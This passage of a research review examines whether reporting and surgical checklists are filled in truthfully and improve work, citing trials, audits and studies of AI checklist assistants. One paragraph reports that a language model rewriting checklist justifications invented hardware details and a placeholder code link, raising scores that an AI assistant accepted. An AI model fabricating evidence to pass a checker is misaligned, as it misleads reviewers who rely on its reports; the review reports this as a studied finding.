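| Barnes and colleagues | Template in a supervised session | 41 | 50% | 71% | 21 (15 to 27) |
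| Blanco and colleagues | Template for a student thesis | 34 | 64% | 82% | 18 (6 to 30), adjusted |
| Struthers and colleagues | Template for authors' own papers | 37 | 50% | 57% | 7 (−5 to 18) |

### Is a form at submission too late?

Many of these researchers suspect that the request comes too late. An earlier study, *GoodReports* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2021), best illustrates this. It compared 20 manuscripts before and after their authors completed a checklist as they prepared to submit to the journal BMJ Open. On average, the manuscripts included 57% of the required methods items before the checklist and 60% after, and 15 of the 20 authors added nothing to their methods. In a separate survey of people who had used the same checklist website, 74% said they had changed their manuscript. These figures do not contradict each other, because the survey had a low response rate and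 covered changes to any part of the paper. Still, the difference is a reason not to judge a form by what its users say about it.

The timing argument combines two claims. One is that authors with a finished manuscript have little time or desire to rewrite it and clear the changes with their colleagues. The other is that the work is already over and, as Struthers and colleagues point out, authors cannot report a step they never carried out or recorded.

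If the first claim alone were true, anyone willing to do the rewriting could fix a paper late. Late fixes do work when the information exists. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, a language model rewrote the abstracts of 651 surgical trials whose full texts were available. Average completeness rose from 9.1 to 17.1 out of 25 for 300-word abstracts. The score does not measure accuracy, but the missing details were evidently easy to find in many of the papers. The husbandry result in IICARus is also consistent with this, because laboratories usually know details such as what they fed their mice.

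The 20 manuscripts give the second claim some support. Seven were protocols for unfinished studies, and these accounted for nine of the 11 items that authors added or reported more fully. An author asked about sample size at that stage can still do the calculation. However, six of the nine items came from a single protocol, so this evidence is weak.

The template results only partly fit the timing argument. The Barcelona students were planning trials, so they could still decide how to handle blinding when they reached the subheading. The students in the trial by Barnes and colleagues had no study of their own to improve, so their gain must have come from better use of information they already had. GRReaT gave authors the template early in the writing but generally after the research, and their gain was smaller and uncertain. The results fall in the order one would expect if both kinds of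 delay matter.

But the studies also differed in how likely people were to use the template. Participants in Barnes and colleagues' study could not easily ignore it, and the Barcelona students were writing a thesis for a degree. The GRReaT authors worked alone, with reminders every six to eight weeks, and could forget about the attachment. Providing a template early has no advantage over a late checklist if nobody opens it. The interval around the GRReaT estimate also just reaches the gain seen in Barcelona, so the two results may not conflict.

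Length is another possible explanation. Among users of the GoodReports website who gave it a lower rating and explained why, 39% said the checklist was too long. Hopewell and colleagues suspect that their combined list overwhelmed authors, and they suggest a core set of items with more guidance on each.

None of these trials gave the same form to one group early and another group late, which researchers would have to do to isolate the effect of timing. *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines* (Blanco, Altman and colleagues, 2019) found 31 proposed ways to improve reporting, of which researchers had evaluated only 11. None of the 11 applied to training, grant applications or protocols. The Barcelona study has since begun to fill that gap. The timing argument is plausible, but it does not justify much confidence that an early form would work by itself.

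### Asking about AI checks at delivery

A form that appears when the consultant uploads the hospital report would probably collect details that are easy to supply, such as the model's name, version and date, which are comparable to the mice's food. It would be much less likely to get anyone to check the booking system. The form should make it as easy to answer "ran the same code again; did not check the source records" as to claim success. Even then, people might not give that answer, since authors sometimes complete checklists inaccurately.

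Late checking is more feasible for AI-assisted work than for animal experiments. A researcher cannot go back and randomly assign last year's mice, but the consultant can still count missed appointments after finishing the draft. The second part of the timing argument is therefore weaker here, if there is still time to check. A form that arrives two days before the deadline could still prompt a recount.

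Independent estimates and notes on who checked what, however, have to go into the working document as each claim is written. GRReaT suggests that sending people a template will not be enough, so a manager might set aside time for the entries or make them part of the assignment. It would also make sense to start with a few claims that could change the client's decision, since a form with a row for every sentence would soon be longer than the ARRIVE checklist.

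A company could test fairly cheaply whether timing matters by giving the same short form to some teams at the start of a project, to others two days before delivery and to the rest at upload. It should then count the claims teams checked and the errors they corrected, because counting completed forms would show very little. In IICARus, about nine in ten authors whose papers were accepted returned the checklist.

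## Do completed checklists match what was done?

People often mark checklist items as complete when they haven't reported or done them. The clearest evidence comes from surgery, where an observer can watch an operation and then compare it with its record. Anyone can compare a research paper with its checklist, but this only shows whether the authors reported each item, not whether they did the work.

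### Checklists and published papers

Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, compared the checklists for 12 randomised trials with the published papers. They chose the trials at random from BMJ Open, PLOS ONE and Trials, which require a completed CONSORT checklist and publish it with the paper. Six of the trials needed a CONSORT extension, for example because the researchers had randomised groups of patients instead of individuals. None used it, although the extensions had been available for over two years.

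For the other six trials, Blanco and colleagues checked six items needed to judge the risk of bias, including the random sequence, allocation concealment and blinding. Only one paper matched its checklist on all six. The most serious problems involved the random sequence and allocation concealment. One checklist listed concealment as described, but the paper reported only that the researchers had made a card for each possible order of the tests and picked one "blindly". It did not explain what stopped staff from knowing the order in advance.

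The mismatches were mostly overclaims, but Blanco and colleagues were looking for overclaims. They marked an item as inconsistent if authors claimed it on the checklist but did not report it adequately in the paper, and as partly consistent if some details were missing or were not where the checklist indicated. They had no grade for items that authors reported but forgot to claim. Six papers are also too few to estimate how often checklists are wrong. Authors completed the checklists at submission, so later editing may explain some of the mismatches, although peer reviewers presumably ask authors to add details more often than to remove them.

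### Records and observation in surgery

At Flinders Medical Centre in Australia, patient notes showed 100% compliance with the surgical safety checklist. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) reports that observers who watched operations there found 3.5% compliance. The hospital then replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached staff and adjusted the process in response to their feedback. Observed compliance rose to 63%. The notes could not have shown this improvement because they were already at 100%.

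Other hospitals had smaller gaps. *Objective Assessment of Checklist Fidelity Using Digital Audio Recording* (Salgado, Barber and Danic, 2019) reports that a US hospital's compliance rate had been 97.6%, but audio recordings showed that teams precisely carried out the checklist 73.6% of the time. *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (2017), which covered several sites, found 86% completion in medical records but 27% by observation.

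The most detailed comparison is *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025), which used video and sound recordings of 45 operations in a Danish gynaecology department. The hospital's checklist has 28 items in the usual three stages: sign-in, time-out and sign-out. A nurse ticks the items on a computer. On average, the records showed 89% of items as complete, but staff said only 47% of them aloud at the right stage. The table gives some examples.

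| Item | Ticked in the record | Said aloud at the right stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's identity, at time-out | 100% | 100% |
| Known allergies | 89% | 82% |
| Team introductions | 96% | 7% |
| Check of the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen | 80% | 2% |
| Patient's position | 96% | 0% |
| Count of sponges, needles and instruments | 100% | 42% |
| Equipment problems | 95% | 8% |

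The last two rows include only operations with a sign-out. There were 42 of these in the records and 36 on video, so at least six operations had a sign-out in the records but not on video.

Some records left out checks that staff had done. At sign-in, staff confirmed the patient's identity aloud in all 45 operations, but the nurse ticked that item in only 39. Nobody gains from such an omission, so at least some of the errors were probably careless.

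### How the definition of compliance changes the gap

The compliance rate for these 45 operations varies widely depending on how compliance is defined and whether it is measured from the records or the video. Both sources show 100% compliance if the team only had to hold a sign-in and a time-out. The average share of items completed was 89% in the records and 47% on video. At least a quarter of the records show a perfect checklist, but the best operation on video had only 72% of items completed.

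A stricter definition of completion widens the gap between the recorded and observed rates, because it lowers the observed rate while a fully ticked form still counts as complete. An observed rate as low as 3.5% can occur even when teams usually complete most of the checklist. If a team completes each of 19 items 84% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete all 19 in only about 0.84^19, or 3.6%, of operations. That would still be a serious problem in a hospital whose notes record 100% completion.

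Pickering and colleagues (2013), in *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, observed 294 operations at five UK hospitals. Teams attempted a time-out in 87.4% of them but communicated all the required information in only 54.9% of those time-outs, or 48% of all operations. An audit could report either 87% or 48% as the compliance rate. Attempt rates ranged from 42% to 100% across hospitals but did not clearly differ by surgical specialty. A systematic review, *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, similarly found that, across studies, teams started the checklist more than 90% of the time but varied widely in how much of it they completed.

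Møller and colleagues also counted a check as incomplete if staff did it silently. The anaesthesia staff checked the pulse oximeter but almost never said so. Whether that makes the tick false depends on the item's purpose. The patient had a working monitor, but the rest of the team had no chance to hear about a problem with it. A consultant who recounts missed appointments alone and ticks "reviewed with a colleague" has made a similar false entry, even if the number is right.

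### Checklists at machine learning conferences

Several machine learning conferences require authors to answer a checklist about their methods, code and data. The best evidence on whether "yes" answers are accurate concerns code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) reports that about 40% of authors submitting to NeurIPS 2019 said they had provided code. At least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Some of the other 28.5% may also have included code that reviewers overlooked. The paper lists the accuracy of authors' answers as an open question.

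For most other items, the evidence is indirect. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but the 664 with "yes" to everything had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below their conference's average. Magnusson and colleagues reasonably suspect that some authors ticked every box just to get through the form, but they did not compare the answers with the papers.

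They also found that reporting seemed to improve on eight of ten items after the checklist was introduced. But the earlier rates came from researchers who had read 50 papers, while the later rates came from authors' own answers. Overclaiming alone could produce such an improvement.

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examines 73,922 answers from the checklists that EMNLP 2025 published for its accepted papers. In 281 of the 1,809 main conference checklists (15.5%), authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to a follow-up that depended on it. For instance, some said they had not used or created any data, code or models, then said they had documented them. The paper's abstract gives the figure for contradictions as 6% and does not explain the difference.

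Authors who answered "no" to a follow-up had to explain why. Of 2,074 explanations, 213 were blank and 721 had ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao count all of these as inadequate but acknowledge that a short explanation can be good enough.

Authors who answered "yes" had to name the relevant section of the paper. Many named the same few sections repeatedly, and the worst checklist had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. Some authors cited their "Limitations" section as a discussion of the risks of their work, although it covered only technical weaknesses. Jinnath and Zhao have paired the answers with the text of the cited sections but have not yet measured how often the text supports the answers.

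Running the code tests the research more directly. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), AI agents audited 133 figures and tables from 36 papers, and humans approved 20 of the problems the agents reported, across ten papers. This is not an error rate for checklists, because a result can have a reproducibility problem even if the authors answered the checklist accurately.

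### Why people tick the wrong box

Unclear wording explains some false answers. CONSORT's item on blinding begins with "if done", so researchers who ran a trial without blinding may think they have nothing to report, although readers need to know that nobody was blinded. Blanco and colleagues suggest deleting the phrase. They also found researchers using "random" in its everyday sense, as when a nurse "randomly opened a preformed envelope".

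The conference question about a link to code caused similar confusion. Among authors who planned to release their code later, some answered "yes", some "no" and some "not applicable", according to comments on the forms. Even a working link may not lead to all the code a reader expects. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) found that only 4,852 of 7,729 code links (63%) in one group of conference papers led to the code for training the model.

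Some forms also make one answer more attractive. Under the NeurIPS template, which appears in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), "yes" is generally preferable to "no", although a "no" with a good reason is acceptable, and papers without a checklist are rejected before review. An author in a hurry could comply by simply answering "yes". *ACL Ready* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2024) reports, without giving figures, that authors often fill in a similar checklist at the last moment.

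Allowing blank answers may not help much. One conference in Magnusson and colleagues' study allowed them, and 7.2% of its authors left the whole form blank. Another 6.4% answered "yes" to everything, compared with 4.5% to 7.3% at the conferences that required an answer.

The Danish records look as if nurses sometimes ticked items in bulk, though none of these studies tested pre-filled answers. In 31 of the 45 operations, the sign-in record was nearly complete, and 12 of its 15 items had a tick every time. One of the 12 was the risk of heavy blood loss, which staff mentioned at only two of the 45 sign-ins.

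The person ticking the box may also not know whether a colleague did the step. In the Danish hospital, only the operating room nurses could mark items, including checks that belonged to the anaesthesia staff. In the other 14 operations, the items missing from the sign-in record were mostly those anaesthesia checks. Perhaps these nurses left blank what they had not seen. If so, the less complete records more accurately showed what the nurses had seen.

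Sharing the work among professions might help, but the evidence is mixed. Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, observed 100 operations at each of two New Zealand hospitals. Where nurses alone led the checklist, teams held a time-out in 99% of operations. Where surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses shared the lead, teams held one in 48%, but participation more often included more than one professional group. The nurse-led hospital had also helped to pilot the checklist for WHO, so leadership may not explain the difference. It still seems sensible for the person who did a check to enter it in the verification record, because a project manager who fills in the whole form has to guess or ask what others did.

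Other steps come at an awkward point in the work. Pickering and colleagues saw a sign-out attempted in only 26 of 294 operations (8.8%) and concluded that it probably did not fit normal routines. The rates at the two New Zealand hospitals were 22% and 9%. In the Danish operations, staff counted the instruments and sponges aloud every time, but often more than ten minutes before they began to close the wound, which was too early to qualify as part of the sign-out. The team could have used another sponge after the count. AI-assisted work has the same problem when someone checks a figure and the model later rewrites the paragraph, but the tick stays in place.

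Dishonesty is the hardest cause to measure because the comparisons in surgery and publishing do not show what people intended. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) rightly argues that a researcher who fabricated results could fill in a checklist as easily as anyone else. But vague questions, haste and second-hand ticks can also produce false answers, so a mismatch warrants asking what happened but is a poor basis for an accusation.

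### Entries that are harder to fill in falsely

Specific entries should be harder to fake than a "yes", although none of these studies compared different kinds of entry directly. The table shows how a consultant might record a check of the hospital's missed appointments.

| Kind of entry | Example | What it takes to make it up | How a reader can test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | "Missed appointments checked: yes" | One click | Repeat the whole check |
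| Location | "See the attendance table on page 12" | A plausible page number | Open the page |
| Count | "11,300 missed out of 50,000 in the booking system" | Numbers that agree with the source | Repeat the count |
| Named discrepancy | "The draft said 14% because the code dropped 5,000 blank rows" | An error that fits the draft, the code and the data | Look for the error in the earlier draft |

A location is the weakest kind of specific entry because an author can supply one without checking anything. In the IICARus trial, authors gave page numbers that nobody at the journal checked, and reporting hardly improved. Page numbers also go out of date because authors don't usually update them after peer review and typesetting. Blanco and colleagues suggest asking for the section and paragraph instead, or making authors update the page numbers before publication, which might also remind editors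 to look at them.

A consultant who found nothing wrong may report a trivial typing error if the form seems to require a discrepancy. The form should therefore accept "none found", along with the number of claims checked and the source used.

Dates and times are useful too, especially if software adds them. The Danish checklist recorded only whether the team had completed the sponge count. A time next to the tick would have shown that the count came too early.

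## What changes when someone reads and tests the record

Reporting improves when someone with the time and skill compares a paper with its checklist and asks the authors for whatever is missing. Reminding ordinary peer reviewers to check has almost no effect. AI systems can do some of the reading, but authors can mislead these systems, and no reader can tell from a document alone whether anyone did the work behind it. Finding out requires rechecking the work, although a client can often learn a lot by rechecking a small random sample.

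### Reminders to peer reviewers

The cheapest option is to use the reviewers a journal already has. Speich, Mann and colleagues tested this in two randomised trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (2023). One trial covered reports of clinical trials at seven journals, and the other covered trial protocols at BMJ Open. For half of the manuscripts, the journal emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly, and asked them to check each item and request anything missing.

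Published trial reports adequately covered 69.3% of the items with the reminder and 66.6% without it, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). For protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%, a difference of 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3). With 243 reports and 178 protocols in the analysis, these results make a large benefit unlikely.

Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers are too busy for another task and may know no more about reporting guidelines than the authors do. Some may also have missed the email, which came separately from the journal's usual instructions. Or reviewers may have pointed out the gaps and the authors ignored their requests. The researchers had not yet analysed the reviewers' comments, so the trials cannot distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. Reviewers who never look need more time, but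 if authors are ignoring requests, editors need to insist on the changes.

### Beginners with a dedicated tool

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) studied reviewers whose only task was to check a manuscript's reporting. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial, and each assessed one manuscript after a short online course. The reviewers used a tool called COBPeer, which split eight CONSORT topics into specific yes-or-no questions. It also had them compare the paper's main outcome with the one in the trial's public registration, to see whether the authors had switched it. The researchers compared these assessments with the journals' original peer reviews, using the judgment of experienced systematic reviewers as the correct answer.

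The beginners classified an average of 6.39 of the nine topics correctly, compared with 5.03 for the usual reviewers. The gap between these averages greatly understates the difference between the groups. Across the 119 manuscripts, 650 of the 1,071 topics were adequately reported, so a reviewer who never raised a concern would have averaged 5.46, more than the usual reviewers did.

The beginners flagged 84% of the inadequate topics, while the usual reviewers flagged 19%. The usual reviewers also flagged 20% of the adequate topics, so their comments were almost no help in finding the real gaps. The beginners wrongly flagged more, 37% of the adequate topics, which works out at about three correct flags and two false ones per manuscript. Some of the false ones may have been real but minor gaps, because the experts counted a topic as inadequate only if it would seriously hinder a systematic review.

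The comparison is a little unfair to the usual reviewers, because nobody had asked them to check these topics and they had the rest of the paper to assess. It measures the combined effect of training, a tool and having only one task. It also measures only detection, because the authors never received the beginners' comments. Speich and colleagues measured what appeared in print, so the two studies do not show that COBPeer would succeed where an email failed.

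### An expert who asks for what is missing

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, followed the process through to the revised paper. They randomised 24 clinical trial reports at BMJ Open, all submitted with a completed CONSORT checklist. For 12 of them, a PhD student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years used the checklist to find eight core items in the manuscript. He wrote a list of specific requests with examples, such as asking authors who had called their trial "double-blind" to say who was blinded. The editor sent this list to the authors with the peer reviews.

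After revision, manuscripts that received the expert's requests adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 for the others. Adjusted for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Authors revised nine manuscripts in response to the expert; six of these reached a perfect score and two more improved. All authors returned their revisions on time.

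The journal rejected three manuscripts from each group, so those six had no revised version to score. Blanco and colleagues assigned them final scores using a formula that gave higher scores to manuscripts that had started out worse, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is an editorial success. The rule is odd, but it did not create the benefit, since the difference was larger, at 1.75 items, among the 18 revised manuscripts alone. The difference disappears only if the three rejected manuscripts in the expert's group would not have improved at all and the three in the other group would have become perfect, which is unlikely.

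A more serious limitation is that the trial involved one expert at one journal, and the expert asked for the same eight items that the assessors later scored. The trial is good evidence that authors answer precise requests, but not that the rest of the paper improves. Earlier evidence can also sound stronger than it is. Blanco and colleagues describe the result of a 2011 trial, which tested an additional review against reporting guidelines, as slightly positive and smaller than its researchers had expected, whereas Speich and colleagues say that expert checks strongly improved reporting in both that trial and this one.

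### Nature's mandatory checklist

From May 2013, Nature and its sister journals required life-science authors to complete a checklist during revision. Authors had to state whether they had taken certain steps against bias and where the paper described them. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared 443 papers from these journals, published before and after the change, with 436 papers on similar topics from other publishers. Assessors worked from copies without dates or journal names.

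For animal experiments, the main measure was the share of papers that addressed all four of randomisation, blinding, sample size and excluded animals. It rose from 0 of 203 papers to 31 of 189 (16.4%). In the other journals, it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after. The 16.4% result was much better than that of the unenforced request in the PLOS ONE trial, but far below the researchers' original target of 80%.

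Most of the improvement came from authors admitting that they had not taken a step. After the change, 63% of papers addressed blinding, but only 23% reported that anyone was blinded. Similarly, 64% addressed sample size, but 15% reported a calculation. Those admissions are still useful, and a verification record would be useful in the same way if it led a consultant who never opened the booking system to say so.

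The study was observational, so the checklist may not explain all of the improvement. Editors and reviewers at these journals were probably paying more attention to reporting at the same time, and few of the comparison papers came from journals similar to Nature. Reporting also seemed to be improving gradually in both groups on everything except sample size. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, which compares Nature with the journal Cell, also cautions that the checklist alone probably does not explain better reporting of animals' sex.

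It is also unclear how strictly the journals enforced the policy. The researchers never saw the completed checklists, so they could not tell whether authors had answered wrongly or editors had let gaps through.

| Who read the paper | Design | Measure | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual reviewers with an email reminder | Randomised, 243 trial reports | Items reported | 67% | 69% |
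| Usual reviewers with an email reminder | Randomised, 178 protocols | Items reported | 46% | 46% |
| Beginners with COBPeer | Same 119 manuscripts, compared with usual review | Inadequate topics flagged | 19% | 84% |
| An expert who sent requests | Randomised, 24 manuscripts | Items reported | 71% | 88% |
| Nature's editors, with a mandatory checklist | Before and after, 392 papers | Papers covering all four items | 0% | 16% |

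### AI systems as readers

An AI system can read every checklist at little cost. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes one that authors could use before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline. For each of the 15 checklist questions, GPT-4 received the paper and the author's answer and justification, then commented on whether they were consistent. Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, and only they saw the comments.

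Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful, and about the same share planned to make changes. But the assistant was not very discriminating. Every submission received "needs improvement" on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half received it on 12 or more. Of the 52 survey responses that described a problem, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness.

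Authors submitted the same paper twice in 40 cases and changed at least one checklist justification in 39 of them. More than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. Goldberg and colleagues examined changes to the checklists but not to the papers, so the assistant may mostly have led authors to write longer checklists. Of the 35 authors who described their planned changes, 14 said they would improve their justifications and six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing.

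The researchers also tested whether authors could raise their scores without changing their papers. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite only the justifications over three rounds, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications described hardware that the paper never mentioned, and one tactic was to supply a placeholder web address for the code. The assistant accepted these inventions. An AI reader, like any independent checker, should therefore look for the evidence in the work itself before it sees the author's explanation.

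Later studies tested whether AI can judge a paper directly. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of 16 models with those of experts on 37 items in 150 published trials. One of the two best models was right 80.6% of the time, but calling every item adequate would have been right 69.7% of the time. The models were poor at finding omissions. The best scored 0.385 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of omissions caught with the share of flags that were correct.

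The models often labelled a missing item "not applicable" because the paper did not mention it, even though the omission was itself the fault. The instructions may have made this worse, because they told each model to list only the items that were missing or not applicable, so anything it overlooked counted as adequate. GPT-4 at NeurIPS had to comment on one question at a time and found fault with almost everything. The form of the request may therefore matter about as much as the model.

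Newer models agree with people more often. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compared assessments of 17 rheumatology papers by ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and five human reviewers with the authors' own checklists. Overall agreement was 85%. It was perfect on simple items, such as whether the paper stated its objectives, but much lower on complex ones, such as how the researchers handled patients who dropped out. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025), the best combination of model and prompt was 85% accurate on abstracts.

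Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, particularly if junior reviewers tend to accept what authors say, as Bilgin and colleagues suspect. On sensitivity analyses, the models were closer to the senior reviewer, who was stricter. The models also seemed to read literally, while experienced people could infer a missing detail from a flowchart. Literal reading may be an advantage when checking a verification record, because a client should not have to infer that a check took place.

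These models are all older than today's best, which would probably miss less. But *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* identifies a limit that better reading does not remove. An assistant can see that a paper includes error bars, but it can't see whether they came from real runs.

### Readers that run the code

AI agents can test some claims by running the authors' code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* describes an audit in which authors listed the command behind each figure or table, the expected output, and whether others could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all. Agents ran what they could, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise. The conference would not publish a paper with an unresolved issue. Authors repaired code, supplied missing material or clarified what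 they had promised, and the reviewers closed all 20 issues, although some results remained only partly reproduced.

A failed check was a poor guide to whether the authors had done anything wrong. Of 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 led to no request, because a check can fail for innocent reasons such as private data or an experiment that takes too long. Three of the 48 successful checks led to a request. The authors' declarations helped the agents interpret these results, and repeating audits with blank checklists changed some of the agents' judgments. A dishonest author could therefore declare a limitation in advance to excuse a failure.

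The audit had no comparison group, but the power to block publication probably helped. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* cites a study of nearly 750 papers at four security conferences, where volunteer committees test authors' code. Introducing the committees brought no statistically significant improvement in whether code was available or worked. At most conferences, such testing is optional and happens after acceptance.

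### Spot audits

A client who cannot afford to test every entry can re-check a random sample. The reasoning is the same as for an error-free sample of claims. If a share q of the entries is false, the chance that n re-checks find at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 5%, 59 re-checks give a 95% chance of exposing the problem, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%.

| Share of false entries | Chance that 10 re-checks find one | Re-checks needed for a 95% chance |
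| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |

These figures are for a very long record. For a record with 200 entries, 10 of them false, 51 re-checks are enough. The auditor must choose the sample after the consultant hands over the record, or the consultant will know which entries to get right.

The re-check also has to catch false entries, which is hard when the claim itself is correct. Suppose the consultant writes "counted in the booking system" without opening it, and the number happens to be right. An auditor who repeats the count will get the same number and pass the entry. If most claims in a report are correct, repeating the calculations will miss most invented checks. The auditor should therefore also ask for evidence that the check was done, such as the query and its dated output.

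### When a false entry stops paying

An audit can also discourage false entries before anyone makes them. Skipping a check saves its cost, c. If the chance of detection is p and the penalty is F, a false entry stops paying when

p × F > c.

Suppose the consultant saves two hours, worth $200, by recording a recount of missed appointments that they never did. The hospital manager re-checks 10 of the record's 200 entries at random and recognises 80% of the false ones among them. The chance of catching this entry is 10/200 × 0.8 = 4%, so the penalty has to exceed $200 ÷ 0.04 = $5,000 to outweigh the saving. Losing a $20,000 follow-up contract would be enough, since the expected loss is $800. If the consultant only has to do the recount after all, the expected loss is $8, which is less than the $200 saved.

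Inventing ten such entries would save $2,000 and raise the chance of being caught at least once to about 34%. A single fixed penalty would have to exceed about $5,900 to outweigh the savings, so the penalty should grow with the number of false entries.

Clients often cannot impose penalties that large, but they can raise the odds of detection for the most important claims. If the manager always re-checks one randomly chosen claim from the four that will decide the hospital's plans, the chance of catching a false entry among them is 25% × 0.8 = 20%. A penalty of just over $1,000 is then enough. The other 196 entries still need an occasional random check, because otherwise the consultant could invent them without risk of being caught.

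None of the studies in this section tested random audits with penalties. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* gives some idea of what happens without them. After a 2016 audit publicly criticised reporting in the Journal of Neurophysiology, the journal's publisher added new requirements to the instructions for authors. In 580 papers from 2019 and 2020, several practices had not improved or had worsened, and 40% of papers did not define a threshold for statistical significance.

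People are also usually less calculating than the arithmetic implies, and a penalty will not fix a badly worded question. The penalty should apply only to false entries, never to an honest "not checked". Otherwise the consultant has a reason to hide skipped checks, which are what the manager most needs to know about.

### What a skilled reader costs

The expert in the trial by Blanco and colleagues spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript and gained 1.43 items, or about an hour per additional item. At $100 an hour, each manuscript would cost roughly $145 to review. Chauvin and colleagues asked their beginners to take no more than 30 minutes but did not monitor the time. Someone would still have to sort the correct flags from the false ones. Chauvin and colleagues propose having juniors screen papers first so that senior reviewers can concentrate on questions that need their expertise.

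Whether a check is worth an hour of an expert's time depends on what error the missing item could hide. The hospital report's 14% implies 7,000 missed appointments, when the true number was 11,300. Suppose there was a 5% chance of an error that large, and each of the 4,300 uncounted appointments would cost the hospital just $1 in bad planning. A recount that would catch the error would save an expected $215, slightly more than the $200 it would cost. The real cost per appointment is surely higher, so this figure was worth an expert's time. For a sentence about when the clinic opened, it is enough for software to check that the entry is not blank.

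## Do checklists make the work itself more reliable?

Surgical checklists have probably prevented complications in some hospitals. Researchers dispute how large the benefit is, and complications did not clearly fall when nearly every hospital in Ontario adopted a checklist under government pressure. Reporting checklists have a different purpose, and a paper that satisfies every item can still be wrong.

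### Fuller papers and better research

Reporting weak methods honestly helps readers but doesn't improve the work. For example, many papers published under Nature's mandatory checklist reported that nobody was blinded, but disclosing this didn't make the experiments any less open to bias.

The trials by Hair, Hopewell, Struthers and their colleagues cannot show whether checklists made research more reliable, because they scored what papers reported and did not test the findings. Authors who first see a checklist at submission might still tone down a conclusion, or plan their next experiment better because they expect the same questions. To find out whether checklists improve reliability, someone would have to randomly assign them to researchers planning studies, then repeat a sample of studies from each group.

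Comparing well-reported papers with badly reported ones would be easier but misleading. Suppose 70% of findings from careful laboratories hold up when others repeat them, compared with 40% from careless ones. If careful laboratories write 80% of the well-reported papers and 30% of the badly reported ones, then 64% of findings in well-reported papers will hold up, compared with 49% in badly reported ones, even if the checklist did nothing to make the findings more reliable.

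### The eight-hospital study

The surgical checklist became famous through a before-and-after study, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009). The study followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, before the hospitals introduced WHO's 19-item checklist, and 3,955 patients afterward. The share who had a major complication or died in hospital within 30 days fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The death rate alone fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

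Giving antibiotics at the right time explains part of the improvement. Teams did this for 56% of the patients who needed them before the checklist and 83% afterwards. The hospital with the largest fall in complications raised this figure from 30% to 96%, and its rate of surgical infections dropped from 20.5% to 3.6%. Excluding that hospital, the overall complication rate still fell from about 10% to 7%.

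One hospital's results are harder to explain. Complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, although teams carried out all six of the measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist. The checklist may have helped through team introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure. Staff may also have taken more care because they were in a study. The improvement did not depend on whether an observer was in the operating room, but staff presumably knew about the study either way.

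Each hospital also had a local project leader, staff training and information about its own weak points, so the study tested the checklist together with a good deal of help in using it.

### Ontario's mandate

From July 2010, Ontario's government made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations before the checklist was introduced with 106,370 after, at 101 hospitals. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Either change could be due to chance.

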